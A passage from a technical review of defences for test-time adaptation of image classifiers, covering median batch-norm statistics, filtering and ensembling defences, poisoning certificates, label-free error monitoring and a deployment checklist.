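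The attacker in these tests was still powerful in some ways. Half of the images in the stream were malicious, and each colour value could change by up to 0.3, or about 77 of 255 grey levels, which is easy to see. The test was mild in another way, because Su and colleagues placed malicious batches between ordinary ones, so the attack worked mainly through the parameter updates. An operator who pools 500 images to compute one set of BN statistics lets the attacker influence those statistics too.

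### Median statistics

A mean is easy to manipulate because one extreme value can move it any distance. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces each channel's mean with its median. It still measures the spread by averaging squared distances, but from the median instead of the mean.

Suppose a channel's genuine values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an attacker replaces the 5 with 50. The table shows what happens to the genuine values 2 and 4:

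| Statistics | Centre | Spread | 2 becomes | 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, before tampering | 3 | 1.4 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mean, after tampering | 12 | 19.0 | −0.53 | −0.42 |
| MedBN, after tampering | 3 | 21.0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Median for centre and spread, after tampering | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Normalizing with the mean puts both values on the same side of zero. MedBN keeps them on opposite sides but shrinks them almost to zero, because the extreme value still inflates the spread. If the spread is instead measured as the median distance from the centre, the tampering has no effect in this example.

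Park and colleagues prove that the median stays within the range of the genuine values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. If the genuine values are normally distributed, 5% malicious values can move the median by at most about 0.07 standard deviations, and 20% by at most about 0.32. These bounds limit the error in one layer's centre, but not the change in the network's predictions.

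Using the median instead of the mean made targeted attacks on BN adaptation much less successful. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attacks succeeded 83.9% of the time with the mean and 19.2% with the median. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images in 200, the success rate fell from 97.8% to 0.4%. The median helped less against attacks on overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, these attacks raised the error from 14.9% to 31.0% with the mean and from 15.2% to 22.3% with the median.

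These attackers knew about the defence and optimised their images against it, which makes the results more convincing. Park and colleagues also tried an attack they call adaptive, which keeps the median of the malicious images close to that of the genuine ones. It was weaker than the standard attack even against ordinary BN, so it adds little evidence that the defence would withstand a better-designed attack.

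MedBN lowers accuracy somewhat when there is no attack, raising the error on ImageNet-C from 66.6% to 69.6%. Using medians for both centre and spread cut the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C to 2.9%, but raised the unattacked error on ImageNet-C to 85.1%, which is higher than the error of about 82% for a standard ResNet-50 without adaptation.

### Filters, averages and altered copies

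Su and colleagues tested a stricter confidence filter than EATA's on CIFAR-10-C, then added two more defences. One trains the network to give the same prediction for an image and an altered copy of it. The other guides the updates with an averaged copy of the network, whose weights change very slowly.

| Defences added to entropy minimisation | Error, uncertain images | Error, confident errors |
|---|---|---|
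| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Confidence filter | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Filter and altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Filter, altered copies and averaged weights | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The filter worked much better against uncertain images than against confident errors. Park and colleagues found the same weakness when they studied attacks on BN statistics, where malicious images tended to have low entropy. Malicious images made up 20% of the images before filtering and still made up at least 15% of those that passed. Altered copies brought the largest improvement against confident errors. Averaged weights were added last, when there was little damage left to prevent, so the table may understate their value.

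An operator can also average BN statistics over time. This reduces the effect of one bad batch, but a persistent attacker can gradually move the average. When Park and colleagues combined the ordinary mean with a running average, an attack on a single batch raised the error on CIFAR-10-C to 21.7%, and an attack on every batch raised it to 28.8%.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, combine predictions from several altered copies of each image. Their method, SAFER, works as follows:

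1. Make several random variants of every image in the batch, each with some blurring or similar smoothing.
2. Run the originals and the variants through the network, and measure how well the features from each version agree with those from the others.
3. Discard the version that agrees least, and give the remaining versions more weight the better they agree.
4. Use the weighted average prediction both as the output and as the signal for adaptation.

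SAFER uses smoothing to weaken an adversarial perturbation, so that the original image stands out from its variants. Koziak and Guo report better resistance to attack, with competitive accuracy on clean images, on three datasets that mix visual styles or sources. Their attacker prepares perturbations in advance on a substitute network. An attacker who knows about SAFER could instead look for perturbations that survive the smoothing.

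SAFER also averages its agreement scores over the batch and discards the same version for every image. If only 5% of the images are malicious, the genuine ones largely determine the scores, so SAFER may keep the original version. Because SAFER makes each image's prediction depend on the rest of the batch, an operator who needs certificates could use it only during adaptation and then freeze the network.

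All of these defences are empirical: none comes with a proof that a given number of malicious images cannot change a prediction.

### Could a poisoning certificate cover the adaptation set?

Certificates against poisoned training data address a similar problem. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, treat gradient-based training as a system whose state changes with every update. They then use barrier certificates from control theory, which are functions of the system's state that separate safe states from unsafe ones. If no permitted change to the data can push training across the barrier, the final model is safe.

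The framework represents the barrier as a neural network fitted to a finite sample of poisoned training runs. A statistical argument then extends the result to runs outside that sample, with a stated level of confidence. Taheri and colleagues report certificates for meaningful amounts of poisoning on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

In principle, this approach could cover TENT, because adapting to 500 images is a short gradient-based training run. The analysis would have to use the entropy loss and treat the BN statistics as part of the state, since the adaptation images change them too. The certificate also holds only for changes to the data within a norm bound, so it would suit an attacker who slightly perturbs existing images better than one who uploads entirely new ones. Nobody seems to have applied the framework to test-time adaptation yet.

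Voting offers a simpler guarantee. An operator could divide 500 images into 15 fixed groups, adapt and freeze one copy of the network for each group, and return the majority prediction. Replacing one image affects only one copy. If the copies vote 12 to 3, an attacker must change at least five votes to alter the result, so replacing any four images cannot change it.

To also cover perturbations of the test image, the operator would certify each copy separately and count only votes whose certified radius is large enough. This takes 15 certificates per image, and each copy adapts to only about 33 images. Even a unanimous vote tolerates at most seven replaced images, or 1.4% of the set, well below the 5% that Wu and colleagues used. The vote could therefore protect against a few bad images, but not against someone who controls a large share of the uploads.

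### Detecting failure without labels

A model can also become unusable without an attacker, either because conditions change more than adaptation can correct or because the updates make the network collapse. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) developed an alarm that needs no labels for the incoming images in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. The alarm estimates a lower bound on the average error since deployment began, and sounds when this bound exceeds the error on the original data by more than a chosen tolerance.

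The method flags each prediction whose uncertainty, one minus the highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. Some flagged predictions are correct, so the share of flags alone would overstate the error. The method subtracts the share of predictions that were flagged but correct on labelled images from the original conditions:

$$\text{error now} \ \ge\ \mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}(\text{flagged}) - \mathbb{P}_{\text{original}}(\text{flagged and correct}).$$

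Suppose the network originally had an error of 15%, and 8% of its predictions were flagged but correct. In fog, it flags 45% of its predictions. The lower bound on its error is then 45% − 8% = 37%, which exceeds the original error by more than a tolerance of five points, so the alarm sounds. The full method lowers the bound to allow for sampling error, using confidence sequences so that monitoring can continue indefinitely.

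The bound rests on an assumption about the flags, averaged over the stream so far:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}(\text{flagged and correct}) \ \le\ \mathbb{P}_{\text{original}}(\text{flagged and correct}) + \mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}(\text{not flagged and wrong}).$$

For classification error, the assumption is the bound rearranged, so one holds exactly when the other does. Confident errors do not violate the assumption, because they increase its right-hand side. But they go unflagged, so the true error can be far above the bound and the alarm may stay silent. Checking the assumption requires labels for the new images, which the operator does not have.

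After every update, the method runs the adapted network on 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions and chooses the threshold that best separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The threshold has to change with the model because some adaptation methods, such as TENT, make predictions more confident over time.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with TENT, SAR and two other adaptation methods. Under the most severe Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, it sounded within 25 steps for all four. It correctly did not sound for unshifted ImageNet images or for a series of satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. When the noise increased gradually, the bound came close to one computed with the true labels. A simpler alarm that treated uncertainty as the error missed the violation in all but one case.

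They also made TENT collapse by setting a very high learning rate, and the alarm sounded soon afterwards. This is encouraging because a collapsed network can be fully confident in its predictions. Recalibration probably explains the alarm, since the best threshold flags almost everything when the network gets nearly all the labelled images wrong.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, which had a probability of at most 20% over a whole run in these experiments, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the model is still good. The guarantee also assumes independent images, which consecutive camera frames are not. Because the alarm tracks the average error since the start, it can react slowly to a late failure. If the error is 15% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 167 batches to pass 20%, before any allowance for sampling error.

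Restarting the monitor whenever the operator adapts the model would shorten this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The assumption failed throughout the test only for the unadapted network under severe noise, which Schirmer and colleagues attribute to the network's fixed threshold. A model that has been adapted and then frozen also has a fixed threshold, so the false-alarm guarantee may not hold for it under a strong new shift.

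The monitor offers little protection against a targeted attack. An attacker who changes the prediction for one road sign barely affects the average error.

### Whether certification amounts to security

*Position* argues that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". An attacked image can also receive a certificate for the wrong class, yet users who hear "guarantee" may drop other safeguards. The paper adds that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search, and recommends showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. It also notes that the usual distance measures are unlikely to cover attacks such as rotating the image.

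Unlike empirical defences, certificates hold against every attack within their radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Position* accepts this argument for certificates when the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance, but an operator can rarely enforce such a limit.

Both arguments are sound, because the theorem proves something narrower than the security of the whole system. The warning about disclosure is sensible, but disclosure doesn't weaken the guarantee, because knowing the radius does not help an attacker succeed inside it. The certificate for an adapted model takes the adaptation set as given, so the operator also has to protect that set from tampering.

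According to *Position*, certification currently gives reliable information only when it fails to produce a certificate. This suggests monitoring how often the smoothed classifier abstains, which requires no labels. If the abstention rate keeps rising, the classifier's majorities are shrinking, and the operator should investigate.

### A checklist for approval

Before an adapted, certified model goes into use, the operator should be able to confirm the following:

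1. **Origin of the images.** The operator knows where every adaptation image came from, and no outside source supplied more than a small share.
2. **Influence of each source.** Leaving out any one source and adapting again changes few predictions on a fixed set of test images.
3. **Accuracy.** On labelled images from the current conditions, with the smoothing noise added, the adapted model beats the original. No important class has become much worse.
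4. **A fixed model.** The operator has stored the final parameters and BN statistics, and incoming images cannot change them. Every certificate identifies the version it belongs to.
5. **A valid certificate.** The noise level and number of samples do not depend on the image, and the system returns the label that it certified.
6. **Stated limits.** The approval record gives the certified distance and states that it covers neither tampering with the adaptation set nor further changes in the weather.
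7. **Monitoring.** Someone tracks abstentions and the estimated error, and regularly labels a few new images.
8. **A way back.** The operator has decided in advance what will trigger a new adaptation or a return to the original model, and has tested the switch.
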